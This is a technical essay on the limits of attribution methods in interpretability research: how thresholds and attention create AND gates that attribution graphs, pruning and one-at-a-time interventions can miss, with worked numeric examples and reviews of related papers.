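Sundararajan and colleagues note that integrated gradients correspond to the Aumann–Shapley method, which economists use to divide the cost of a project among its participants. That method determines how much each participant should pay, but doesn't show whether the project would collapse if one of them withdrew. They also acknowledge that they have not addressed interactions between inputs or "the logic employed by the network".

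The defence seems right for two interchangeable inputs, but it is less clear what is fair when the inputs differ. The function min(x₁, x₂), which is an AND when its inputs are binary, outputs 1 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that integrated gradients from a zero baseline give all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input along the whole line and the slope in x₂ is always 0. Shapley values give 1/2 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result. But a score of 0 for x₂ is misleading, because setting x₂ to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

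Shapley values have their own awkward cases. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) considers x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂, with both inputs equal to 2 and a baseline of zero. Shapley values split the credit equally, which the paper describes as naive because the function is much more sensitive to x₁. Integrated gradients give x₁ a share of 100/101. The equal split is reasonable for measuring the effect of removing an input, since removing either one makes the product 0, but much less reasonable for measuring the effect of changing an input by 1%.

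The choice of baseline determines what integrated gradients measure. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey show that integrated gradients give 1/2 to each input from a baseline of (0, 0), but 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂ from a baseline of (1, 0). Both results are correct, but the second takes x₁ as given and measures only what x₂ adds. With a baseline of (1, 0), b would score 1 for the AND, 1/2 for the average and 0 for the OR, which are its removal effects. Integrated gradients can therefore distinguish the three functions, but only if the researcher uses more than one baseline.

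In practice, an equal split may be better than crediting only one input. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network on simulated DNA sequences, with one output that should be on only when two short patterns, GATA1 and TAL1, were both present. On some sequences that contained both, gradient times input and integrated gradients missed the relevance of TAL1. A version of their method, DeepLIFT, corrected this by treating positive and negative contributions separately. On min(x₁, x₂), the same version gives each input half the credit, although this does not identify the AND.

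The larger problem for the defence is that people usually want credit so they can tell what would happen if something changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials that interpreted near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

They prove that such inferences are unsafe for any method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the total difference from the baseline, and linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. Shapley-based methods and integrated gradients meet both conditions. For reasonably flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, someone who sees only the scores cannot be sure of predicting better than random guessing how the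 output responds to changes near the current input. Completeness allows the model's behaviour far from the input to affect the scores as much as its behaviour nearby, so two models can have the same scores and respond to changes in completely different ways.

This is a worst-case result, and extra assumptions about a model can rule out the worst cases. For linear models, for example, the scores are reliable. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on eight standard datasets, and they recommend testing the change of interest directly on the model. This takes little computation with two inputs. A score of 1/2 is compatible with a removal effect of 1, 1/2 or 0, and evaluating f(1,0) and f(0,1) determines which it is. The defence therefore works for dividing up credit but not for deciding which features to ablate.

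Comparing several first-order methods can't replace these evaluations, because the methods can agree while missing the same thing. Xie and Al-Moubayed's *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026) contains an apparent example. They trained a small nonlinear classifier to detect sentiment from SAE features of GPT-2 small, and scored the features with integrated gradients, gradient times input and SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. The methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of each feature's steering effect in GPT-2 at only 0.20 to 0.28.

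The experiment does not test whether interactions cause this gap. Xie and Al-Moubayed never changed a chosen pair of features to measure its interaction effect, and the scores explained the classifier, whereas the measured effects were on GPT-2's own logits. They also repeated the comparison with a linear classifier, in which features cannot interact, and the correlation was about the same, at 0.26.

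## Hidden AND gates in thresholded transcoder features

Testing whether two inputs form an AND usually requires running the network with each one missing. For transcoder features, a researcher can often calculate the answer instead. With attention and normalisation frozen, a feature adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold. The researcher can therefore use the edges in the attribution graph and the threshold, which the graph omits, to calculate how the feature would respond to losing any of its direct inputs.

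Suppose three sources, A, B and C, have edges of 3, 2 and 1.5 to a feature, which gives it a preactivation of 6.5. The table lists the activation that each combination of inputs would produce at three possible thresholds:

| Inputs present | Sum of edges | Threshold 1 | Threshold 4 | Threshold 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
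| B, C | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| A, B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

With a threshold of 1, any single input activates the feature. With a threshold of 4, the rule is A AND (B OR C), because B and C together reach only 3.5. With a threshold of 6, the feature needs all three inputs.

The attribution graph is identical in all three cases. The feature's incoming edges sum to 6.5 whatever the threshold is, and JumpReLU outputs 6.5 unchanged, so the outgoing edges are the same too. With a biased ReLU, ReLU(h − θ), where θ is the threshold, the outgoing edges would differ because the feature would output 5.5, 2.5 or 0.5.

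Changing the constant in a threshold unit can turn one gate into another, as is well known. In *DNF-Net* (2020), a network design for tabular data, the AND and OR units have the same weights but different constants. For two inputs that are each 1 (true) or −1 (false), the sign of x₁ + x₂ + 1 gives OR and the sign of x₁ + x₂ − 1 gives AND. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) likewise treats AND, OR and majority votes as one family of threshold gates.

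### Edges as votes

A feature of this kind is a weighted voting game, in which each member has a number of votes and a proposal passes if its supporters' votes exceed a quota. The edges are the votes and the threshold is the quota. For a coalition S of inputs, the value of the game is

v(S) = Σ_{s∈S} A(s→t) if this sum exceeds θ, and 0 otherwise

The table's columns show this function at three values of θ. The voting-game reading follows from the formulas that Ameisen and colleagues published, but they do not propose it. It covers only direct inputs. If A also feeds into B, removing A from the real model changes B's edge as well, and the reading leaves out that effect.

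A minimal sufficient set is a coalition that makes the feature fire but would no longer do so if it lost any member. Listing these sets is equivalent to stating the feature's rule. As the threshold rises from 0 to 6.5, the same three edges produce seven different rules:

| Threshold | Minimal sufficient sets | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 up to 1.5 | {A}, {B}, {C} | A OR B OR C |
| 1.5 up to 2 | {A}, {B} | A OR B |
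| 2 up to 3 | {A}, {B, C} | A OR (B AND C) |
| 3 up to 3.5 | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} | any two |
| 3.5 up to 4.5 | {A, B}, {A, C} | A AND (B OR C) |
| 4.5 up to 5 | {A, B} | A AND B |
| 5 up to 6.5 | {A, B, C} | A AND B AND C |

The size of an edge is a poor guide to an input's role in these rules. At a threshold of 3.2, the three inputs are interchangeable, even though A's edge is twice the size of C's. At 4.7, C does not affect whether the feature fires, but it still adds 1.5 to the activation when A and B are both present.

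A feature's margin is its preactivation minus its threshold. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) uses the same definition for JumpReLU features. Removing a group of inputs silences the feature exactly when their edges add up to at least the margin. At a threshold of 1, the margin is 5.5 and no single edge reaches it, so no input is necessary. At a threshold of 4, the margin is 2.5 and only A's edge reaches it, so only A is necessary. At a threshold of 6, the margin is 0.5 and each of the three edges reaches it, so all three inputs are necessary.

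A graph could therefore show the gate with one extra number per node, either the threshold or the margin. It would also need to include the total of any omitted inputs. Listing the minimal sufficient sets is practical only when there are few inputs. For example, a feature that needs any 10 of 20 equal inputs has 184,756 such sets, so it is much better to state that rule than to list them.

However, a small margin is not enough to show that a feature detects a combination. If an uninterpretable error term raised the total from 6.5 to 6.56 and the threshold were 6.52, the error term would be necessary too. The feature would be so close to its threshold that losing even a small input like this one would switch it off. The claim that a feature is an AND of A and B is more convincing if the feature stays off when either input is missing, even when the other is as strong as it ever gets. Checking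 this requires many prompts, and an attribution graph covers only one.

### Influence scores and pruning

The error grows along a path because influence scores multiply the inputs' shares from node to node. In the example, C's share is 1.5/6.5, or 23%, at every threshold.

Suppose this feature is the weakest input to a second feature, which has the same threshold and also receives edges of 3, 2 and 1.5. C's influence on the second feature is then 0.23 × 0.23, or about 5%. If both thresholds are 1, this exactly matches the effect of removing C, which lowers the first feature from 6.5 to 5 and the second by 5%. If both thresholds are 6, removing C silences the first feature, which leaves the second with an input of only 5 and silences it too. The graph still assigns C an influence of 5% in this case. With a third layer of the same kind, C's influence would be about 1%, but at thresholds of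 6, removing it would still silence all three features.

Pruning then removes inputs with low influence. Suppose a graph consists of A, B, C, the first feature and one logit, which gets all its input from that feature. The influences are 1 for the feature, 0.46 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.23 for C. The feature and A account for 73% of the total, and adding B would exceed the default cutoff of 80%, so the pruned graph is a chain from A to the feature to the logit. This chain is a reasonable summary if the threshold is 1, since A alone would fire the feature, but if the threshold is 6, it omits B and C, which the feature also needs in order to fire.

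The same thing happens to the invented "say Austin" feature from the earlier sections. Default pruning drops "capital" from its graph. But at a threshold of 2.0, where the feature is an exact AND, removing "capital" would turn the feature off and lower the Austin logit by 82%, from 2.2 to 0.4.

Ameisen and colleagues chose their cutoffs by hand to keep graphs readable, and they call them arbitrary. Other researchers have adopted them, including for image generation in *DifFRACT*, where the pruned graphs still had a median of 310 nodes for image features and 493 for text features. The completeness score partly reflects the problem because it counts pruned inputs as unexplained. In the example, 3.5 of the feature's 6.5 units of input would be missing. But the score would be the same whatever the feature's threshold, so it does not show whether the missing input is essential.

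One possible fix is to keep enough inputs to each surviving node that their sum exceeds its threshold. This would keep only A at a threshold of 1, A and B at 4, and all three at 6. Displaying thresholds would also help readers spot bad pruning, since anyone who saw inputs of 3 and 2 next to a threshold of 6 would know that something was missing.

In a real graph, a small but necessary input would have low influence and a large ablation effect. Ameisen and colleagues plotted influence against ablation effects between features for three prompts and reported relatively few such points. They also found that influence predicted a feature's effect on the output better than its activation or its direct edge to the logit did. These results are decent evidence that extreme cases are uncommon among individual features.

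Ablating a single feature gives weaker evidence about concepts, because several similar features often represent one concept. Suppose A is three features with edges of 1 each, the target's total input is 6.5, and its threshold is 4. Removing one of the features leaves 5.5, so no single feature is necessary, but removing all three leaves 3.5 and silences the target. Ablating features one at a time would miss this gate. Ameisen and colleagues group similar features by hand into "supernodes", and ablating the whole group is a better test of whether an input is necessary.

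### Inhibitory inputs and silent features

Negative edges make the rule harder to see. If a fourth source, N, has an edge of −2, activating it has the same effect as raising the threshold by 2. A feature with a threshold of 1 then needs any two of A, B and C instead of any one. A feature with a threshold of 4 needs all three instead of just A and one other.

The minimal sufficient sets must now include absences. At a threshold of 4, they are "A, B and C", "A and B without N" and "A and C without N". Influence scores cannot represent these absences. If the algorithm takes absolute values, N gets 24% of the credit for an activation it reduces, more than C's 18%. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, but N would then have no influence.

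With a threshold of 6, the feature's preactivation of 4.5 is too low for it to fire. The feature is then missing from the attribution graph, which by default includes only active features. So a graph can omit what may be the most important event on a prompt, that one feature kept another inactive.

Ameisen and colleagues describe a real case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model has "can't answer" features that implement an AND NOT, because a question activates them unless features for a familiar person suppress them. When a question concerns Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive, so the graph omits them and the edges that suppressed them. The researchers found the mechanism by pairing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and focusing on features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair.

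This method requires a guess about which prompts to compare. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more general search for silent features that are "one ablation away" from being active, meaning that their shortfall is smaller than the size of one of their negative edges. The example feature qualifies because it falls short by 1.5 and removing N would add 2. This search is difficult because a large dictionary has tens of millions of silent features.

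Averaging over many prompts does not avoid the problem. Two features can have a large weight between them without ever being active together, so researchers who study weights across prompts often discard pairs that never co-occur. But this also discards strong inhibition, because a feature that reliably silences another is never active at the same time as it.

### Measurements of features crossing the cutoff

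Li measured how often such crossings happen in sparse autoencoders for Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, two small open models. Most of them used TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring features (16 or 32 here) and sets the rest to zero. Li set one active feature to zero and recorded which features the next layer's autoencoder then selected.

The TopK selection changed in 74% to 89% of cases. The features that entered or left accounted for 73% to 84% of the total squared change in activations, even though an ordinary attribution graph predicts no change for features that enter. With an autoencoder that used plain ReLU, features crossing zero accounted for only 5%, because a feature that crosses zero under ReLU starts from a tiny activation. JumpReLU resembles TopK because a feature that crosses its threshold jumps to a sizeable activation. But the percentages may not apply to JumpReLU,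 because its thresholds are fixed, while TopK makes features compete for places, so one can enter because another has left.

Li's proposed "margin graph" adds the predicted change to every feature's score, including those of silent features, and then reapplies the selection rule. On the main pair of autoencoders, this reduced the median relative error from 0.74 to 0.12, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. Given the number of features that would become active, the method identified them with 85% precision. Choosing the silent features closest to the cutoff (margin alone) gave 43%, and choosing those with the largest predicted increase (edge alone) found almost none. Searching for silent features that a single ablation would activate therefore requires both the margin and the edge.

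The method was slower than rerunning the affected layer on a data-centre GPU, taking 10.3 milliseconds for 48 interventions instead of 2.9. More importantly, better predictions about features did not lead to better predictions about the model's behaviour. Li inserted the predicted activations into Pythia-70M and measured its preference for verbs that agreed with their subjects. The average error was 0.285 logits for the margin graph, 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.237 for assuming no change.

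Li attributes this to the autoencoder's reconstruction error. When features switch on and off, the decoded activations change by more than the model's own activations do, and a change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess. The test inserted the change in decoded activations without the change in error. Some of the switching therefore appears to come from the dictionary rather than the model, so a gate inferred from a feature's threshold still has to be confirmed in the original model.

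### Adding numbers that end in 6 and 9

The clearest real example of a hidden AND comes from arithmetic. Given "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku computes the sum's approximate size and its last digit along separate paths, then combines them to produce 95. The last-digit path includes what Ameisen and colleagues call a lookup-table feature, which is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. This feature promotes features for sums ending in 5.

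The model needs features like this because a threshold unit cannot recognise a sum in one step. A feature's preactivation is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. Therefore its preactivations h must satisfy

h(1+4) + h(2+3) = h(1+3) + h(2+4)

Because inputs have no interaction effect on a preactivation, as shown earlier, a feature's preactivations for 1+4 and 2+3 have the same total as its preactivations for 1+3 and 2+4. If the feature fires for both 1+4 and 2+3, both of those preactivations exceed the threshold, so at least one of the other two must exceed it too. A feature for "the sum is 5" would therefore also fire for 1+3 or 2+4. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. The model avoids this constraint by first detecting particular pairs of digits and then adding up the detectors that share an answer.

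The edges into a lookup feature do not show that it detects a pair. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" each contribute 2. The feature needs both digits if its threshold is 3 but only one if its threshold is 1, and the graph for 36+59 would be the same either way.

Ameisen and colleagues identified the rule by recording the feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They could measure the whole function this way because arithmetic has so few cases. A feature that detected 6 and 9 perfectly, firing only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, would be active on 200 of the sums. One that fired whenever either number ended in 6 or 9 would be active on 3,600. When the researchers had only examples of ordinary text, they mistakenly thought that a lookup feature for 6 and 9 represented sums ending in 5.

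The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic prompts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports it in tables of astronomical measurements, where an interval of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 ends at minute 45. It also reports the feature in academic citations, such as one to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume appeared in 1995, which the model can calculate by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. Replacing the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the model's prediction from 1995 to 1998, as 9 + 9 = 18 would suggest. This is strong evidence that later layers use the feature as the result of a digit sum. It does not test whether both digits are required to activate the feature, because the replacement shows only the effect of the feature's output.

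In the experiment on the inputs, suppressing the last-digit features of either number also suppressed the lookup feature and everything after it on that path, while the rough-size path stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98 when the features for the 6 were suppressed and 91 when those for the 9 were. Both digits therefore seem necessary, as in an AND gate, although the strength of the intervention complicates this conclusion.

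### What interventions can reveal

Ameisen and colleagues have a good reply to the complaint that their graphs hide thresholds. They state that features interact linearly only up to the preactivation, and that a feature's activity is the sum of its edges "up to its activation threshold". Anyone with access to the transcoder can also look up the thresholds. Ameisen and colleagues present the graphs as sources of hypotheses, which they test by intervening on the original model, where every gate operates normally.

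Interventions can reveal gates. In the three-input example, setting each source to zero in turn distinguishes the thresholds of 1, 4 and 6. At 1 the feature stays active after every removal, at 4 it stays active after the removal of B or C but not A, and at 6 every removal turns it off. However, removing one input at a time would not distinguish a threshold of 1 from one of 3.2, where the feature needs any two inputs, because the activations after each removal are 3.5, 4.5 and 5 in both cases. Distinguishing them requires removing two inputs at once.

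Published interventions cause a bigger problem because they are usually stronger than removal. They often set a feature to the negative of its original value, which subtracts its edge twice. In the example with a threshold of 4, reversing A, B or C gives a preactivation of 0.5, 2.5 or 3.5. The feature turns off each time, so all three inputs look necessary, although only A is. Even with a threshold of 1, reversing A turns the feature off, so part of an OR would look like part of an AND. The arithmetic experiment suppressed the lookup feature's inputs with such reversals, so its results are weaker evidence that the feature is an AND than the feature's behaviour on the 10,000 sums.

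No such complete record exists for facts. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state that Dallas is in, and the model correctly added "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "say Austin". A weaker shortcut bypasses "Texas".

The researchers suppressed each group of features in turn. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unaffected. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that were not capitals. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features produced "Sacramento", as it did in Gemma-2 2B.

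The model could give these answers whether "say Austin" is an AND of "Texas" and "capital" or the two inputs' effects simply add. Suppose "Texas" adds 3 to the logits of Austin and Houston, while "capital" adds 3 to those of Austin and Sacramento. Austin wins with 6. If an experimenter reverses "Texas", Austin falls to 0 and Sacramento wins with 3. Reversing "capital" instead makes Houston win. In this example, the model needs both inputs to answer "Austin" only because it picks the word with the highest logit.

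Telling these explanations apart would require all four values of the interaction formula, measured on the activation of "say Austin". Suppressing one group at a time leaves out the case in which both are absent. The thresholds of the "say Austin" features would be a useful check because, together with the edges, they predict all four values.

The same limitation affects attribution graphs built from other units. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weight matrices of a small, 67-million-parameter language model into simple parts and graphed how these parts influence one another. They acknowledge that such a graph "does not represent the functional relationship between upstream and downstream nodes". It shows how strongly one node influenced another on a prompt, but the graph alone is not enough to compute the model's output. They still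 consider the graphs useful as a basic picture of information flow.

The missing function is much simpler in a transcoder graph, where it is one threshold per feature. In the graphs of Bushnaq and colleagues, the parts on either side of an MLP's nonlinearity are connected through many neurons, and each neuron could in principle combine all the parts that feed into it. They roughly estimated how much this happens by measuring how often two parts are important at the same time and feed strongly into the same neurons. Most pairs overlapped little. Many of the large overlaps were between parts of the same larger component, or involved a few parts that overlapped with almost everything. This is some reason to hope that the interactions are few enough to study, but the measure does not show whether any of them affects the model's output.

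## Attention scores as products of feature pairs

A transcoder feature can act as an AND because its inputs must together exceed a threshold. Attention heads produce conjunctions by multiplying features at one token position by features at another.

A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can attend to. The dot product of a query and a key is the attention score:

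s = (W_Q x_q) · (W_K x_k) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

Here x_q and x_k are the residual stream at the query and key positions, W_Q and W_K are the head's weight matrices, and W_QK is W_Qᵀ W_K. Most models also divide the score s by a constant, which W_QK can absorb. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights by dividing each position's exp(s) by the sum of exp(s) over all positions.

If a dictionary writes the two residual streams as sums of features, with activations a and decoder vectors d, multiplying out gives

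s = Σ_i Σ_j a_i · a_j · (d_iᵀ W_QK d_j)

where i runs over the query position's features and j over the key position's. Every term needs both of its features, since setting either activation to zero removes it. The interaction effect of i and j on the score is exactly their term, because every other term involves at most one of them and cancels out of the formula for I. Two features on the same side have an interaction effect of zero. The score is therefore bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each side when the other is fixed.

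Real dictionaries reconstruct the stream imperfectly, so each side also has an error term and a bias, which form pairs like any other entry. The normalisation denominators must be frozen as well. In models with rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys according to their positions, W_QK also depends on the distance between the two tokens.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head at the second "Aunt" in a text compares it with an earlier "Sally":

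| Query side | "Name of an aunt or uncle" (activation 3) | "First name" (activation 2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" (activation 2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Bias | 0 | 0.6 |

The score is 4.0. Removing "Aunt" lowers it by 3.4, and removing "name of an aunt or uncle" lowers it by 3.0. The removal effects of all four entries sum to 8.0, twice the score, because each term counts once for its query feature and once for its key feature. These effects also don't show which query feature matched which key feature. If two pairs each contributed 2 to a score, removing any one feature would lower the score by 2, even if the pairs swapped partners.

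### What frozen attention leaves out

Attribution graphs treat attention weights as constants, so they omit a feature's effect on those weights. Suppose the only other position the head can attend to has a score of 2.0, so "Sally" gets a weight of 0.88. Without the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature, the score for "Sally" would fall to 1.0 and its weight to 0.27, so the head would carry less than a third as much information from that token.

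Ameisen and colleagues describe two prompts where this omission hides the main step. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph's edges from "Sally" features to "say Sally" features and to the logit show that the model copied the name, but not why the heads attended to "Sally" instead of another word.

The standard explanation is induction, which researchers had already worked out in two-layer models. An early head records on "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", a later head attends to the token with the matching record and copies that token. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs are in a sense a step backward here, since older methods could reveal this match.

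The other prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. In the graph, the answer "B" is traced mainly to a feature active on tokens following "(b)", which explains almost nothing about how the model chose 1945. In a separate investigation, the researchers found three "correct answer" features that were active on the right option, and interventions showed that these features were important.

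### Query-key attributions

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing information to attribution graphs. For a given head and pair of positions, the method computes every term in the double sum, including those for biases and errors, and lists the terms by size. These terms, called query-key (QK) attributions, add up to the attention score.

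To know which heads to examine, the researchers also compute how much of each edge every head carried. They call this the head loading. For a source feature s and a target feature t, the loading of head h is

a_s · a_t · (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) · attention_h(p_s, p_t)

where v_s and v_t are the features' decoder vectors, V_h and O_h are the matrices that transform what the head carries, and the last factor is the attention weight between the two positions. A researcher can start from an edge, find the heads with the largest loadings and read the QK attributions for those heads. The pairs are in a list attached to the edge, since an ordinary edge has only one source.

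Head loadings are hard to compute in transcoder graphs because an edge can span many layers, and the number of possible paths through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore used SAEs trained on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But edges through an MLP are no longer linear in these graphs, so the threshold calculation from the previous section doesn't work on them. The method makes conjunctions in attention visible but makes those in MLPs harder to read.

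### What the case studies found

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads combined a general search for names with a specific search for names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested the specific search by suppressing the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally" only where the heads used them as keys. This left what the heads could copy from "Sally" unchanged, but the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunt names instead. The result is strong evidence that the features affected the answer through attention.

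In a longer version of the prompt, with "Aunt Mary Sue", a query feature for "Mary" at the second "Mary" interacted with a key feature for "token after 'Mary'". Query and key features for names of aunts and uncles also interacted with each other. The cross terms between these two pairs were weak, so the score was mostly a sum of two conjunctions, either of which could raise it alone.

On the multiple-choice prompt, the key side had "correct answer" features. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on a tool for studying attention heads, describes the matching query feature as "about to say an answer to a multiple choice question". Kamath and colleagues found that "correct answer" also interacted with the query-side bias, so the heads tended to attend to correct answers even without a multiple-choice question. The feature pair's own term is an exact conjunction, but the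 query feature's overall effect is closer to amplifying this tendency.

The attributions explain how the heads found the option marked as correct, but not fully how the model identified 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features seemed to combine features for 1945 with features for the end of the war. Error nodes hid the inputs that came from other tokens, so the researchers could not trace this step further.

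Another objection is that "correct answer" features can't be the whole explanation for multiple choice. The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* reports tests of Llama 3 models on prompts that put the question after the options. A model generally can't mark an option as correct while reading it if it hasn't seen the question. Yet a 70-billion-parameter model answered 92% of a set of easy science questions correctly in this format, compared with 99% when the question came first. Nearly the same heads contributed most to the answer in both formats.

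This is good evidence that Llama has another mechanism, but weaker evidence against the account of Haiku. The same head can respond to different feature pairs on different prompts, and a list of heads would not show this. QK attributions for both formats would be a better test.

The clearest example of a conjunction is how Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues found concordance heads, which attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and discordance heads, which did so when they didn't. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the attention score in concordance heads and lowered it in discordance heads, while "red" and "banana" had the opposite effect. Suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear evidence that the model first computed the banana's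 colour and then compared it with the colour in the question.

A query feature can also interact strongly with one key feature and hardly at all with another. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) compared selected feature pairs with 1,000 random pairs in a head that selects multiple-choice answers. The interaction between a query feature for refusing and redirecting and a key feature for harmful content was 3.4 standard deviations below the random average, so this pair strongly reduced attention. The same query feature barely interacted with a "correct answer" key feature.

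Most interventions don't isolate a pair, because changing a feature changes all of its pairs. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) traces one pair of units, found by factoring the weights, in a model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer. The pair added 4.26 to the attention score on average but lowered it for the first token. Removing the query unit shifted attention sharply towards the first token, as expected from the pair's contributions. But this also removed the unit's products with every other key unit, so the result doesn't show how much of the shift came from this pair.

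### Competition between positions

The conjunction is exact for the score, but the head uses the attention weight, which also depends on the scores of other positions. For example, three positions with scores of 6, 3 and 0 have weights of about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002. If the first score drops to 0, the second position's weight rises to 0.91, although none of its own feature pairs has changed. The head therefore attends to the second position only when the first is not a strong match, which is an AND NOT across positions.

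Kamath and colleagues can inspect the attributions at every position, including negative ones, but have no automatic way to identify which competing positions matter. Luger and colleagues likewise point out that a head could implement "attend to A if present, otherwise B" by giving A higher scores, and that studying one pair of positions at a time would miss this.

Such competition appears to be common in GPT-2 small. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, searched the model for "absence rules", in which a distracting token draws attention away from the token that would activate an output feature and also lowers that feature's activation. They found absence rules for over a quarter of the features they studied in the first layer. They also found a few counting rules, in which the output depends on which of two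 patterns occurs more often. Reading the texts that most strongly activate a feature would rarely reveal either kind of rule, because those texts usually don't contain the distracting token.

### Many heads and many pairs

Several heads can share one connection. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. They suspect that later heads compensated when earlier ones stopped attending, because freezing the attention patterns of the other heads more than halved the number needed.

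Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) made attention easier to interpret by retraining GPT-2 to use only 0.22% of its attention connections, with little loss in prediction quality (*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*). On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the connection from "large" features to the answer "small", compared with more than forty heads in the original model. Both "opposite" and "large" features drove the keys of these five heads. However, retraining may have changed the mechanism, so a simple explanation of the sparse model may not apply to the original.

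It is also unclear whether single heads are the right units. Luger and colleagues suspect that some behaviours are spread across heads and can't be seen by studying any one head alone, but they know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

The number of terms also grows quickly. With 100 active features at each position, one score has 10,000 feature pairs. A 100-token prompt has 5,050 pairs of positions, so one head would have about 50 million terms. Listing only the largest terms makes a score readable, but the many small terms left out could still matter together.

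Even a readable list of feature pairs may not give a general rule for what a head does. Luger and colleagues studied a head that attends between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The attributions paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the other token, which suggested that the head covered every year from 1000 to 1999. But when they varied the year, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

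### Crediting one side at a time

The attention score is linear in the query and the key separately, so a researcher can hold one fixed and divide the score among parts of the other instead of listing pairs. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) do this without a dictionary. They compare queries and keys that match in some chosen respect with ones that don't, and use the difference to find the directions responsible for the match.

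The researchers applied the method to prompts such as "the jam is in box Z", followed by a question about where the jam is. They divided each attention score into a part for the order in which items appeared, a part for the item's identity and an unexplained remainder. Changing the key in either the order directions or the identity directions moved some attention to another box, and changing both moved most of it. Researchers must choose the features in advance, so the method is better for testing a suspected match than for discovering one.

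In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) divide scores among whole components, such as heads and MLP layers. Their framework treats attention and MLPs as the same operation, in which scores determine how much of each stored value to output. In attention, the scores come from queries and keys, and the values come from other positions. In an MLP, the scores are the neurons' preactivations, and the values are the neurons' output vectors.

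Their interaction score measures how strongly an upstream component affects these scores. For attention, they hold the query fixed, compute the component's contribution to the score at each key position, and take the standard deviation across positions. The standard deviation suits attention because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output. For example, contributions of 5, 5 and 5 have no effect on the attention pattern and a standard deviation of 0, while contributions of 0, 0 and 3 have a standard deviation of 1.4. For MLPs, they use the length of the vector of contributions to the neurons, because a uniform change does matter there.

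They checked the scores by removing components' outputs from the inputs of either later attention layers or later MLPs and measuring how much worse the model predicted text. In 156 knockouts in Pythia-6.9B, the rank correlation between score and damage within a layer averaged 0.86 for attention and 0.90 for MLPs. Across five Pythia models, it ranged from 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and from 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs.

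These correlations are impressive for scores that require no interventions to compute, but they aren't evidence about conjunctions. "Interaction" here means one component's influence on another, and the score includes the whole query without showing which part of it matched. A component that writes large vectors would also tend to have a high score and cause more damage when knocked out. The researchers chose components spread across the range of scores in each layer, which probably makes the correlations higher than they would be in a random sample.

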